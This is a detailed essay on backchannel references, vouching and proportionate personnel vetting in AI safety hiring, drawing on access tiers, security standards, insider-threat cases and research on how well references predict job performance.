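# Vouching and Backchannel References in Hiring for Sensitive AI Safety Work

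## What vouching and backchannel references are and why AI safety employers use them

A backchannel reference is an account of a job candidate that an employer gets from someone the candidate did not name as a reference. Employers in many industries collect them. Organisations working on AI safety, which aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, have additional reasons to do so because the field is small and some of their staff handle material that could do damage if misused. Some people in the field criticise the practice, partly because a candidate may never find out whom the employer asked or what they said.

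In an ordinary case, a team of twelve that tests AI models for dangerous abilities might have a finalist for an engineering job. The hiring manager has phoned the two former supervisors the candidate listed, and both were warm but not very specific. The manager then notices that an old colleague spent a year in the same lab as the candidate, and writes to ask, "We're close to an offer. Did you two work together? Is there anything we should know?" The colleague replies within the hour that the candidate was careful and discreet, and adds, "I'd trust them with anything we had."

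All three people who answered are referees, people who give an employer an account of a candidate. The supervisors gave listed references, because the candidate named them. The colleague gave a backchannel reference, and it would still be one if the manager had told the candidate about the message beforehand. In *Checking References* (2022), a chapter of a guide to recruiting software engineers, Osman describes hiring teams looking through a candidate's LinkedIn connections for people to ask, often without the candidate's knowledge.

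The colleague's last remark was also a vouch, a statement that someone deserves trust, which puts the speaker's own reputation behind that person. Much of AI safety hiring grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement concerned with doing the most good. In *Weaver's Quick takes*, a comment on the EA discussion forum, Weaver writes that bad work by Weaver would reflect on whoever had made the referral. Weaver can now refer others, and has to decide each time whether to take the same risk.

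The colleague might instead have said that people in the laboratory quietly told newcomers to keep their distance from the candidate, admitted to never learning why, and asked the manager not to repeat it. That warning would have come through a whisper network, an informal chain of private warnings about people that is kept from those in authority. If the manager then put the name in a file of people never to interview, and passed it to friends who hire elsewhere, that would be the start of a blacklist, which is a record or shared understanding that keeps named people out of work or events, usually without notice or appeal. A friendly message can lead to such a file in a few steps, even if nobody involved means any harm.

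### What a sensitive hire may handle

The most obvious case is model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who steals a copy can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and the developer cannot get the copy back.

Other material is less like property. An infohazard is true information that could cause harm if it spread, such as a reliable method for getting a model to help with a weapon, or a list of the gaps in a laboratory's monitoring. Confidential policy work might be a draft rule that an official has shared for comment. If it leaks, the official will not share the next draft, even though the leak may injure nobody. Unpublished evaluations include tests of what a model can do and the results of those tests. If the test questions get out, developers may train on them, deliberately or not, and a good score is then weak evidence of the model's ability. The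 results may also concern a model that its developer has not yet released.

An organisation that does this work depends on other people's willingness to share sensitive information with it. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do on their own, uses the trust it has earned by handling confidential information carefully as a selling point in its advertisement for a technical post, *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*. A single indiscreet employee could destroy much of that trust.

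Work tests are poorly suited to finding that employee. A test can show in an afternoon whether a candidate writes good code, but very little about what they do with a secret when they are tired, annoyed with their employer, or trying to impress a friend. People who have worked with the candidate for a year may have seen them in similar situations, so the manager seeks them out.

### Why employers ask around

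Michelle Hutchinson defends the practice in detail in *Some surprising hiring practices I follow*, an EA Forum post that draws on more than ten years of hiring and some grantmaking in effective altruism organisations. The post is about hiring in those organisations generally, not for sensitive AI roles in particular. Hutchinson has found a broad range of references very useful, ideally from people who have worked with both the manager and the applicant.

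Part of the argument is that people give more honest references to recruiters they know. Hutchinson compares the situation with recruiting senior legal executives, where the pool is small and the recruiter already knows people who have worked with a given candidate. Those people tell the truth because they will have to work with the recruiter again. A former supervisor loses nothing by overpraising a candidate to a stranger who will never call again, but has a reason to be accurate with a hiring manager whose help they expect to want next year.

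The other part is calibration. A manager who has worked with a referee knows roughly how well the referee judges the skills in question and how effusive they tend to be. "Very good" is stronger evidence from someone who rarely praises anybody than from an enthusiast, and the manager cannot tell which of the two a stranger is.

I̶t is fair to object that candidates stay in a small field too.

A referee who shares a doubt about a candidate today may, in two years, be working with that candidate or applying to them for a grant. Osman notes that in software hiring, too, referees close to a candidate may not want a negative remark traced to them. An interviewee in *New talent is coming to AI safety*, an EA Forum analysis of the field's hiring, held back criticism of one organisation's process because that organisation also gives references and talks to others the interviewee might approach. Because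 people in the field deal with each other repeatedly, referees suffer for lies that come to light, but they can also suffer for unwelcome truths. Whether a referee is candid probably depends on whether they expect to need the hiring manager or the candidate more, and on whether the manager can keep a confidence.

Hutchinson does address a related problem, that the people who know a candidate best usually have a conflict of interest. They tend to like the candidate and have often chosen to keep working with them, and labmates benefit when the candidate wins a grant. Hutchinson would still listen to them, but give their views less weight the more serious the conflict is.

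Team size also matters. In Hutchinson's comparison, a large company or a local council can absorb one mediocre hire, while one mediocre early employee can decide whether a start-up succeeds. This point concerns competence and applies only partly to security. A big laboratory is no safer than a small one from theft of model weights, since it too can lose them through a single person.

Employers in the field seem to fear the wrong hire. *New talent is coming to AI safety* draws on 18 interviews with experienced professionals trying to enter the field and seven with organisation leaders and talent practitioners. Seven of the professionals described hiring as conservative, and the interviews include accounts of employers who explicitly preferred an empty post to the risk of a wrong hire. Most of the professionals came forward after an earlier article on the same theme, so they may well have had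 a harder time than most applicants. By contrast, a commenter on the analysis who has worked in regulated financial and professional services said that firms there largely accept bad hires as a normal part of business and worry more about leaving a post open.

Candidates pick their listed referees. Osman warns that very few of these referees will give a low score when a recruiter asks for a number, and that most people will not describe a colleague's greatest weaknesses to a stranger. Hutchinson notes that large companies and local governments often confirm only the job and its dates, which spares them disputes over bad references but leaves the next employer with no information about the candidate's character. A backchannel referee usually has some tie to the hiring team. Osman reports that some recruiters expect more candour for this reason, but calls the research on references inconclusive.

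A short message to a mutual acquaintance also looks attractive because the rest of the application may be losing value. *New talent is coming to AI safety* reports that one organisation received 670 applications for a single post. Recruiters described résumés that matched the job description too exactly to be authentic, and applicants who could not talk about the experience they had listed.

According to Osman, senior people in places such as Silicon Valley are so densely connected that hiring teams will almost certainly use back channels. Anthropic has its headquarters in San Francisco and METR works from Berkeley, so the use of back channels in AI safety hiring may partly reflect how local technology companies hire.

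### What people in the field say they do

No one knows precisely how common backchannel references are in AI safety or how often they are right. The 25 interviews are about the closest thing to field data, and they measure neither. The remaining evidence is testimony and published policy.

The testimony suggests that asking around is normal. A commenter on Hutchinson's post agrees that informal references are very useful, but has seen them become more frequent and is concerned enough to turn down most requests now. In *Benefits of being rejected from CEA's Online team*, a hiring manager for the Centre for Effective Altruism reassures applicants that if anyone asks about them later, the manager will either have forgotten them or be enthusiastic. This reassurance implies that hiring managers in the field do ask around about applicants.

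Written policies vary a good deal. The most explicit is the *Website Privacy Notice* of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, last updated in May 2026. It tells applicants that 80,000 Hours may ask "trusted informal advisors" for "formal or informal references in recruiting", and that other organisations may share data with it about their own job applicants, employees and volunteers. Nearly identical clauses appear in the *Privacy policy* of Forethought, a research institute, and in a 2024 copy of the *Privacy Policy* of Effective Ventures, the charity that used to house 80,000 Hours. All three were probably based on one template, so they should not count as three separate decisions. A privacy notice also lists what an employer reserves the right to do, which may be more than it does in a typical hiring round.

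The large AI companies describe narrower reference checks in their privacy notices. Anthropic's *Applicant and Employee Privacy Notice*, which covers the UK, the EU and several other countries but not the United States, provides for contacting a candidate's professional and academic referees after Anthropic has decided to make an offer, to confirm information the candidate supplied. Where the law requires it, Anthropic will tell candidates about screening results that could affect the offer and let them respond. The applicant section does not mention informal references. OpenAI's *Global Privacy Notice for Employees, Applicants and Candidates* lists references from a previous employer, and background checks where the law permits them, but it dates from October 2023 and practice may have changed since.

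Employers may check references long before making an offer. For the cohorts of its Fellows Program starting in May and July 2026, Anthropic included a reference check in the initial application stage. The fellows mainly use open-source models and public interfaces, so protecting secrets can hardly be the only reason for the check. But over 40 per cent of earlier fellows received a full-time offer, so references taken for the programme can also affect who later joins the company. A commenter on *Takeaways from EAF's Hiring Round*, an older post about recruitment at the Effective Altruism Foundation, argued for checking references between application and offer, when deciding whom to invite to a work trial, to spare both sides trials that would not lead to a job.

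Other employers emphasize their own assessments of candidates. As of December 2026, METR's *Careers* page lists work tests, interviews and an in-person trial of about two days. It does not mention references, though that does not rule out informal inquiries. The funder Coefficient Giving has graders mark work tests without knowing whose they are, and says it wants the person who can do the work best "rather than deciding based on personal rapport". Yet under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it advertised for a recruiter whose duties included requesting referrals and conducting references. These practices are compatible because an employer can grade tests anonymously and still ask about candidates at another stage.

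Employers can also look beyond the candidate's own choice of referees more openly. *Our technical hiring process* (2023), from the AI company Generally Intelligent, describes how the team uses what it learned in the interviews to request specific references after a trial project. The employer chooses whom it wants to hear from, and the candidate knows. Outside the field, the software company Sourcegraph promises in *Reference checks* never to hold a reference call without the candidate's explicit consent.

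### The two errors

An employer checking a candidate can err by admitting someone who does harm or by excluding someone sound. With the same quality of information, guarding harder against one error means making more of the other. A manager who rejects candidates on any doubt will keep out some dangerous people, but also sound people whom an acquaintance doubted for a minor or passing reason. Only better information reduces both errors, and it is unclear how often a message to a mutual acquaintance provides it. The commenter who worries about informal references says that nearly all their best hires came from following a well-designed process, and that the exceptions were people they had already worked with extensively. Their experience supports relying on first-hand knowledge of a candidate more than it supports relying on someone else's.

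Rejecting a sound candidate harms the employer as well as the candidate. *New talent is coming to AI safety* points out that anyone who takes short timelines to powerful AI seriously should count each month of a vacancy as a month of lost work. But this error is much harder to see than a harmful hire, which often comes to light. The sound candidate just goes away, and the same commenter complains of never learning how good the rejected people were. A reply on Hutchinson's post offers a partial remedy. People tend to apply to several similar organisations, so managers can watch how those they turned down get on elsewhere. This works only if somebody else hires them. If every manager in a small field has heard the same warning from the same person, nobody will hire the candidate, and the managers will never see evidence that the warning was wrong.

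## Deciding which roles need a trust check and what it should look for

How hard an employer should guard against a harmful hire depends on what the person will be able to access, and job titles are a poor guide to that. A senior researcher who works only with public models and publishes everything has little to leak, while a junior systems administrator who can reset passwords may be able to open almost any file in the organisation. An assistant who keeps the director's calendar knows which officials visit, and some of those officials would mind that getting out more than anything in the researcher's notes. So a manager does better to start by listing what would seriously harm the organisation if lost or exposed, and who can access each item.

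People can often reach more than their work requires, and the list of roles that need a trust check has to account for that. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) cites five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, who say the company kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access to it could see details of sensitive projects unrelated to their work. The repository's size and complexity may once have deterred some intruders, but AI agents can now search it for them. OpenAI replies that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared one does not hold model weights.

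An employer with an arrangement like that can check every engineer as if each had the most sensitive access, or it can narrow what most engineers see. Narrowing access is usually better where practical, because it doesn't require anyone to judge a colleague's character.

### Four tiers of access

*Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, a July 2026 article in the online law and security policy journal Just Security, sets out a detailed proposal for AI companies. Its central rule is that the depth of a check should match the harm the person's access could cause. The article concerns foreign employees and US export controls, but this rule would suit any hire. US government agencies already grade their own posts by potential damage and investigate the people who hold them accordingly.

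Under this proposal, most employees would need only status and list screening, which roughly means establishing their nationality and immigration status for export purposes and checking their names against government lists of restricted parties. People who query unreleased models, or test models for dangerous chemical, biological, nuclear or cyber abilities, would also have their foreign contacts reviewed. The few who could move raw model weights or disable a model's safeguards would face a detailed questionnaire and continuous vetting, meaning checks throughout their employment.

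The table below builds on that proposal by adding the use of references and a tier for confidential work, both largely outside the scope of an article about export controls.

| Access | Typical work | Possible harm | Proportionate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary:** nothing sensitive | Events, public research, work on open models | Poor work, bad treatment of colleagues | Identity and right to work; status and list screening where export rules apply; listed references |
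| **Confidential:** other people's unpublished material | Draft policy, evaluation results, partners' data | Partners stop sharing; test questions become useless | The same, plus questions about discretion to someone who shared confidential work with the candidate |
| **Hazardous:** unreleased models or dangerous findings | Biological, chemical or cyber evaluations | Dangerous knowledge spreads; the lab breaks export law | The same, plus a review of foreign contacts, travel and financial ties; logs of what the person asks the model |
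| **Critical:** power to move weights or disable safeguards | A few infrastructure and security posts | Someone steals the model or runs it without limits, and nobody can undo it | The same, plus a detailed questionnaire, continuous vetting, and controls that prevent anyone from acting alone |

Most jobs at small AI safety organisations probably involve only ordinary or confidential access. For these, a proportionate check is a few well-chosen questions to people who have seen the candidate handle something private. Reviewing an events manager's foreign contacts would use up money and damage goodwill to address a risk that the job hardly carries.

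People also move between tiers. An engineer may join to work on public tools and be running cyber evaluations a year later. If the employer checks only at hiring, the engineer gets hazardous access after only an ordinary check. It makes sense to do a deeper check when the access changes, which is one reason to give new hires sensitive access in steps, a practice called staged access.

### What the security standards ask about people

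For the most sensitive roles, Just Security suggests that labs adapt SEAD-4 (Security Executive Agent Directive 4), the guidelines US officials use to decide whether a person may see classified information or hold a sensitive post. Of the directive's thirteen headings, the article picks out foreign influence (people abroad who could put pressure on the candidate), foreign preference (conduct that puts another country's interests first) and financial vulnerability (debts that can give someone a motive to sell secrets). Other headings include personal conduct, criminal conduct, outside activities and the handling of protected information. Officials weigh all of this together and can discount a problem that is old, minor or resolved.

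A former colleague could say something useful under a few of the SEAD-4 headings. Someone who shared an office with the candidate may well know how they handled restricted documents, but is unlikely to know about their debts or who calls them from abroad. Government investigators can request official records, and an applicant who lies on the government's questionnaire risks prosecution. A private employer has much weaker tools. If a hiring manager tries to fill in the SEAD-4 headings by messaging acquaintances, the answers on the most serious points will be guesses. Asking third parties about a candidate's relatives or finances also invites discrimination and may be unlawful in some places. If a lab needs this information, it should get it through a formal process that the candidate knows about.

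Foreign nationality is a poor warning sign because it covers too much of the field to pick out the few people who would steal from it. Just Security argues against treating every foreign national as a presumptive risk, and cites an estimate that roughly 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were foreign-born or foreign-educated. Restrictions by nationality can also be hard to apply. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it would need a licence to release two of its models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, to any foreign person, including people inside the United States. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it suspended access worldwide and cut off its own foreign employees as well. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

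The article points out that under US arms-export rules, nationality alone does not bar access either. Under one provision, companies look for "substantive contacts" with certain countries, such as regular travel there, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business or financial ties. This is better than judging by nationality, though a literal-minded reviewer could still count a weekly call to one's parents as continuing contact with foreign nationals. The reviewer has to ask what the contact is about and whether the other person could want something from the lab. Individual review also has legal limits. The policy under the same arms rules is to refuse license applications for Chinese nationals, so a lab may have to keep them away from some weapons-related tests however well they have behaved.

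*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research organisation RAND, defines five security levels for AI developers according to which attackers their defences could probably stop. At level 1 a developer can keep out amateurs, at level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders, and at level 5 (SL5) the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. The levels describe a whole organisation's defences, so a candidate cannot be rated "SL5". For staff, the report's main recommendations are to reduce the number of people who can access the weights and to run an insider-threat programme. The SL5 Task Force has since proposed a standard for the top level. According to Just Security, the standard combines graduated vetting with monitoring and access controls, so the lab's security does not depend on having judged everyone correctly.

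### Five failures and who might have noticed them

"Can we trust this person?" is too vague a question to put to a referee. It could refer to at least five different failures, and former colleagues are well placed to notice only some of them.

Theft for a rival or a state is the most serious risk, and a colleague is unlikely to see it. In March 2024 the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges accusing Ding, a Google engineer, of copying AI trade secrets to a personal account while secretly affiliated with Chinese companies. If the indictment is right, Google's network records could have revealed the copying, and people at the Chinese companies knew of the affiliation. But Ding had good reason to hide both from colleagues.

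A case at Twitter, outside AI, followed a similar pattern. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Two Former Twitter Employees and a Saudi National Charged* describes the defendants' alleged roles in looking up users' private information and passing it to representatives of Saudi Arabia. One of the former employees was later found guilty of acting as an agent of a foreign government, although the department's *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo* also lists not-guilty verdicts on five fraud charges. A colleague in such a case might notice, at most, someone asking a lot of questions about matters outside their job, which researchers do constantly and usually out of curiosity.

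Leaks are somewhat easier to predict, because habitually indiscreet people reveal things in front of others. Few people will know who sent a particular document to a journalist, but colleagues will remember someone who passed on salary figures or repeated what an outside partner had said in confidence. Interviewers can also see indiscretion for themselves. A candidate who tells them about a former employer's unpublished results will probably share the new employer's results too.

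A referee may also call someone who raised an alarm a "leaker" or "disloyal". The staff who worried about OpenAI's security took their concerns to senior leaders and the board, according to AsiaOne, and some came away believing that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. A manager who resented those complaints could easily have described those staff as difficult to their next employer. An AI safety organisation presumably wants to hire people who speak up about danger, so it should ask what the candidate disclosed, to whom, and whether they tried other routes first.

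A former colleague can help most with identifying carelessness. Careless people seldom hide it, since they don't think they are doing anything wrong. They leave laptops unlocked, share a folder with the whole company, or paste a confidential draft into a public chatbot, and their colleagues have to clean up afterwards. The referee should also say what the workplace's security rules were. AsiaOne reports that OpenAI used to keep much of its research documentation on GitHub and Slack, and a conscientious person in a workplace like that may look lax to someone from a stricter one.

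The risk of someone mistreating colleagues grows more with their power over people than with their access to secrets. Someone who bullies juniors will do harm on an events team just as they would on a weights-security team. Former colleagues often know about the mistreatment, but those who do tend to be assistants, interns and direct reports, and candidates usually list supervisors as references. A supervisor may honestly report never having seen a problem. A previous employer may have a record of complaints but often won't share it.

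The last failure, if it counts as one, is when someone leaves to use what they have learned in a way their employer thinks is harmful. In April 2025, three people who had worked at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, announced a start-up called Mechanize. It said it aimed to automate the entire economy, and it planned to build simulated workplaces and other training material for AI systems. Critics in AI safety objected that money and trust given to Epoch for research in the public interest had helped to launch a company that would speed up AI development. The founders argued that automating work would make people enormously richer.

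A reference probably could not have helped there. Nobody had stolen anything, and people may take a job with no idea that they will one day start a company. The founders' opinions were not secret either. Matthew Barnett, one of the three, had argued publicly on the EA Forum in 2023 against an indefinite pause in AI development. A backchannel inquiry into what someone really believes about AI risk would mostly measure how well they fit in with the people being asked, and an organisation that filters its researchers this way will hear less disagreement about whether its plans are sound. If an employer cares about what staff do after they leave, it can ask candidates about their plans, state its expectations and have them sign a confidentiality agreement. None of this will stop someone from changing their mind, which an employer in a free labour market has to accept.

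### The OpenAI recording-device case

A criminal case from autumn 2026 helps show what each kind of check could have found. On 9 October, FBI agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national and an engineer at OpenAI. Prosecutors charged him with installing a hidden recording device in a conference room at the company's headquarters, where executives met each other and sometimes government officials. No court has tried the charge, and the claims about his conduct below are allegations.

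Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that investigators found dozens of meeting recordings, many of which may contain trade secrets. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) describes a court memo in which prosecutors wrote that Alfozan was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family throughout 2025 and 2026. The royal allegedly tried several times to recruit him for an AI venture in Saudi Arabia, and he answered that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. OpenAI fired him and, after the arrest, said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

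*OpenAI bugging case comes to court* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that a magistrate judge kept Alfozan in jail on 19 October, after questioning whether a $1 million bond that the Saudi government offered to guarantee would bring him back if he fled. On 24 November the same judge granted release on a $1 million bond, citing insufficient evidence of spying for the Saudi government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence had told the court that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that he stole trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. Prosecutors replied that their investigation was not complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The day after the judge granted release, they moved to have it revoked, and KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to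 Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* gives the hearing date as 3 December. His lawyer says he is complying with all the conditions of his release.

OpenAI hired Alfozan in July 2025. He had been an engineer at Meta, then joined a start-up that went through the Y Combinator accelerator, and had been a permanent US resident since 2020. His court case provides unusually good evidence of what referees might have said about him. Slashdot's *More Details on Arrested Saudi OpenAI Employee* (2026) reports that his lawyers gave the court 46 letters of support, including letters from former Meta colleagues, ten founders and chief executives, and more than a dozen engineers and engineering managers. Three long-term friends guaranteed half of his bond, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026), risking up to $500,000 on their opinion of him.

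A hiring manager in 2025 could evidently have spoken to many well-placed people and come away reassured, even allowing that defence lawyers do not file unflattering letters and that supporting someone's release on bail is not the same as recommending them for a job. Those people judged him correctly if the allegations are false. If the allegations are true, either people who had worked beside him for years missed it, or there was nothing yet to see, since the recordings that prosecutors describe date from after he was hired. The manager would have heard much the same praise in each case, and so could not have used it to tell them apart.

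Formal vetting might have turned up the royal contact. Prosecutors say it ran throughout 2025, including the months before he was hired, and a review of substantive contacts covers this kind of tie. But the messages were on WhatsApp, where an employer cannot look, so a private review would have depended on his mentioning them. A government agency might have had other ways of finding out. Even then, the contact would not have settled much, because many people know someone powerful in the country they come from, and it is no offence. At best, the lab could have discussed it with him, limited his access and asked him to report any offer of work from abroad. Continuous vetting would have mattered more here than the initial check, since prosecutors quote a message from May 2026, ten months into the job, in which the royal told him that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the US did.

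It is also unclear whether a lab following Just Security's proposal would have reviewed his contacts, since that depends on whether his work involved unreleased models or hazardous tests. The harm alleged by prosecutors came from an engineer being able to get into a room where executives talked, which no tier of model access covers.

Controls inside the company had to address the rest. According to a court filing described by AsiaOne, Alfozan used an AI tool meant for employees to search for internal documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and about which OpenAI officials were likely to attend meetings with Saudi ministers. No referee could have predicted those searches. A company could block them by restricting travel documents to the people who arrange the travel, or detect them by reviewing unusual queries. It could also lock executive meeting rooms and search them regularly.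 OpenAI found the device and identified a suspect itself, but prosecutors say dozens of meetings had already been recorded. Researchers quoted in *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) also concluded that AI companies need tighter controls on what employees can access.

Such controls slow people down, which may be why companies put them off. Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders feel they can't give up speed for security. OpenAI says it invests heavily in protecting against insiders as well as outside attackers. In August 2026, two months before the arrest, an OpenAI executive moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of AsiaOne's sources.

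### Counterintelligence staff and government help

The large AI companies have also been hiring people to catch spies. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports figures that Reuters compiled from the workforce-data firm Revelio Labs.

| Company | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, to mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 9 | 14 | 33 |
| OpenAI | not given | 9 | 22 |
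| Nvidia | not given | not given | 16 |

Most of the salaries are between $200,000 and $500,000. The counts depend on how Revelio classifies jobs, and some of the roles may involve tracking hackers more than watching staff. The companies have also grown, so part of the rise would have happened anyway. Still, hiring at both Anthropic and OpenAI more than doubled in a year, and most of that year had passed before the arrest in October.

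These specialists can pay attention after the hire, which a reference check cannot do, since someone who honestly passes every check can still be approached later. Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative whom Ma quotes, was talking about executives, but what he describes could happen to any employee. An approach may start at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app, and seldom begins with a request for secrets. The signs are subtle, such as a relationship that moves unusually fast or a new friend who keeps bringing up sensitive business.

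The US government has offered to help with the part of vetting that private employers do badly. National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), issued in early June 2026, directs the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to build partnerships with willing AI companies to secure the most advanced models. It lists "assisting with personnel vetting" as one form the help may take. In an arrangement imagined in Just Security, the government would keep the sensitive intelligence and send the lab only a recommendation about a person's access. This could reveal a hidden tie to a foreign intelligence service that no employer would find alone, and it might ease the conflict with California's law on investigative reports.

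When an agency gives a lab a recommendation without reasons, the lab cannot check it and the candidate cannot answer it. Agencies make mistakes, such as confusing people with similar names, and an engineer rejected because of one might never learn of it. After an adverse recommendation, a lab could reduce the harm by considering limits on the candidate's access before it considers refusing the job, and by asking the agency to provide a way to appeal.

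The help is also unlikely to reach most of the employers who rely on backchannel references, because the memorandum is about companies with the most advanced models. A policy institute with eight staff, or a small team of outside evaluators, probably won't get an intelligence agency to look into its finalists, and it can't afford a counterintelligence officer at $200,000 a year. It can limit what each person sees and ask people who have worked with the candidate about them.

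## How much a reference should change a hiring decision

Most small employers will have to rely on what former colleagues tell them. Personnel psychologists have studied such accounts for decades and found that they predict a person's work a little. They know much less about whether references predict betrayal or indiscretion, which a manager filling a sensitive post may care about more. Simple arithmetic helps more with that question than the studies do, because it shows how little a warning can mean when the problem is rare.

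### How well references predict ordinary work

Psychologists judge a selection method by its validity, the correlation between the scores it gives candidates and their later job performance. A validity of 0 means the method is useless, and 1 means it is perfect. Researchers measure validity by scoring a group of people with the method and correlating those scores with how well each person does the job, usually as rated by a supervisor.

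*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarised 85 years of research on hiring methods. Reference checks had a validity of 0.26 for predicting job performance. Structured interviews, in which every candidate gets the same questions and interviewers score the answers, had a validity of 0.51, and work samples, in which candidates do part of the job, had 0.54. References were slightly worse at predicting how well people learn in training, at 0.23.

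The 0.26 correlation between references and performance includes a correction for inaccurate supervisor ratings. A common estimate of the correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same worker is only 0.52. This noise lowers the correlation researchers observe, so they divide it by the square root of the ratings' reliability. If the reliability was 0.52, the uncorrected correlation was about 0.26 × √0.52, or 0.19. The corrected figure is a better guide to how well references predict actual performance, and the uncorrected one to how well they predict the next supervisor's ratings.

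If references were worthless, the candidate with the better reference of two would turn out to be the better worker half the time. With a validity of 0.26, this rises to about 58 per cent of the time, and with a validity of 0.51, to about 67 per cent. Both figures assume that reference scores and performance follow a bell curve.

Schmidt and Hunter report that in managerial and professional jobs, someone who outperforms 84 per cent of their colleagues produces about 48 per cent more than the average worker. By their formula, a candidate whose references are better than 84 per cent of applicants' should produce about 12 per cent more than average. That is well worth two phone calls, but it isn't enough to outweigh a clearly better work test result.

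### Why 0.26 is a rough guess

Schmidt and Hunter warn that the studies behind the figure predate the lawsuits over bad references that former employees began bringing in the 1970s and 1980s. After those lawsuits, many American employers would confirm only dates and job titles. By the time Schmidt and Hunter wrote, 19 states had passed laws protecting employers who give references in good faith, and they thought references might recover some of their value. A backchannel referee speaks privately and may ignore a company's restrictions on references, so the legal problem may affect backchannel references less. But the figure covers reference checks in general, and a higher figure for backchannel references would be a guess.

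Researchers have since revised many of the validities Schmidt and Hunter published. In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared the old estimates with those they had published a year earlier.

| Method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
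| General mental ability test | 0.51 | 0.31, later 0.23 |
| Ratings by co-workers | 0.49 | no estimate |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| **Reference check** | **0.26** | **no estimate** |
| Years of job experience | 0.18 | 0.07 |

Several of these fell because researchers had been adjusting too much for range restriction. Employers mostly hire people who score well, so a study of employees covers only part of the range of scores, which makes a method look weaker than it is. Researchers therefore adjust the correlation upwards. Sackett and colleagues explain that researchers had been taking the size of the adjustment from studies that followed applicants into the job and applying it to studies of existing staff, which needed little adjustment. About 80 per cent of the studies were of existing staff.

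Nobody has put the reference figure through the same revision, so the right-hand column doesn't show that references now beat a casual interview and come close to a work sample. Overadjustment for range restriction cannot have inflated the reference figure, because Schmidt and Hunter lacked the data to make that adjustment for references. But they also lacked the data to adjust work samples, and that estimate still fell by 0.21. Newer studies of references could lower the 0.26 in the same way.

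The figure could also be too low. Lado (2012), in *Chequeos de Referencias, Habilidad Mental General y Experiencia*, points out that employers usually save money by checking references only for candidates who have done well in everything else. They also hear mostly praise. Both narrow the range of scores, which makes it harder for studies to find a relationship. So it is unclear whether the figure is too high or too low.

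How much a reference adds to the rest of the application matters more than its validity alone. Schmidt and Hunter calculated that adding references to a mental ability test raises the combined validity from 0.51 to 0.57. For lack of data, they assumed that references and ability scores are uncorrelated. That assumption was probably wrong, because Lado pooled the relevant studies and found that references mainly measure mental ability and experience. If the correlation were 0.3 (an invented number), references would add about 0.01 instead of 0.06. With the revised validity of 0.31 for ability tests, they would add about 0.05.

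A hiring manager learns little from a referee who calls the candidate brilliant and experienced, because the work test and the CV mostly cover that already. The referee adds new information by describing what the candidate did with a confidential draft.

Research on university admissions has reached similar conclusions. *A Meta-analysis of Letters of Recommendation in College and Graduate Admissions*, by Kuncel and colleagues, pooled studies of how well letters predict grades, performance ratings, research output and whether students finish their degrees. According to NeoAcademic's *Do Recommendation Letters Actually Tell Us Anything Useful?* (2014), the letters predicted weakly and added little to test scores and earlier grades. They added somewhat more, though still not much, to predictions of who would finish a graduate degree, which the researchers think depends more on motivation. The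 largest of the analyses drew on 16 studies and most on five or six, so the estimates are imprecise. Still, someone who has watched a student for a year plausibly knows things about their persistence that no exam measures. They may also know things about the student's discretion, which the meta-analysis did not cover.

### Whether referees agree with each other

If two people who both know a candidate give unrelated accounts, at least one of them is a poor guide. *Letters of recommendation* (Baxter, Brock and colleagues, 1981) examined 80 letters about 40 applicants to graduate school. The letters did little to distinguish the applicants, and writers describing the same applicant did not agree. A closer analysis of some of the letters suggested that the writers' lack of familiarity with the applicants probably didn't explain either finding.

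Disagreement between letters doesn't establish that a letter reveals more about its writer than about the candidate. A thesis supervisor and a laboratory manager may describe the same student differently because they saw the student do different things. A direct test would compare letters by one writer about several candidates with letters by several writers about one candidate, and see which set is more alike. But it's reasonable to suspect that it does. Aamodt, Bryan and Whitcomb (1993) attribute the poor predictive record of letters partly to characteristics of the writer and of the reader. Two managers can read "works very independently" and form opposite impressions.

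*Letters of recommendation: Controversy and consensus from expert perspectives* surveyed 575 people in personnel-related professions. They agreed that inflated praise is a problem that may never go away, and that readers give more weight to letters from people they know or from prestigious institutions. Giving more weight to a known writer fits Hutchinson's case for asking referees whose standards the manager has learned, but prestige is harder to defend as a reason, since a famous laboratory contains both harsh and generous judges. The survey describes how readers weigh letters, and they may be wrong to weigh them that way.

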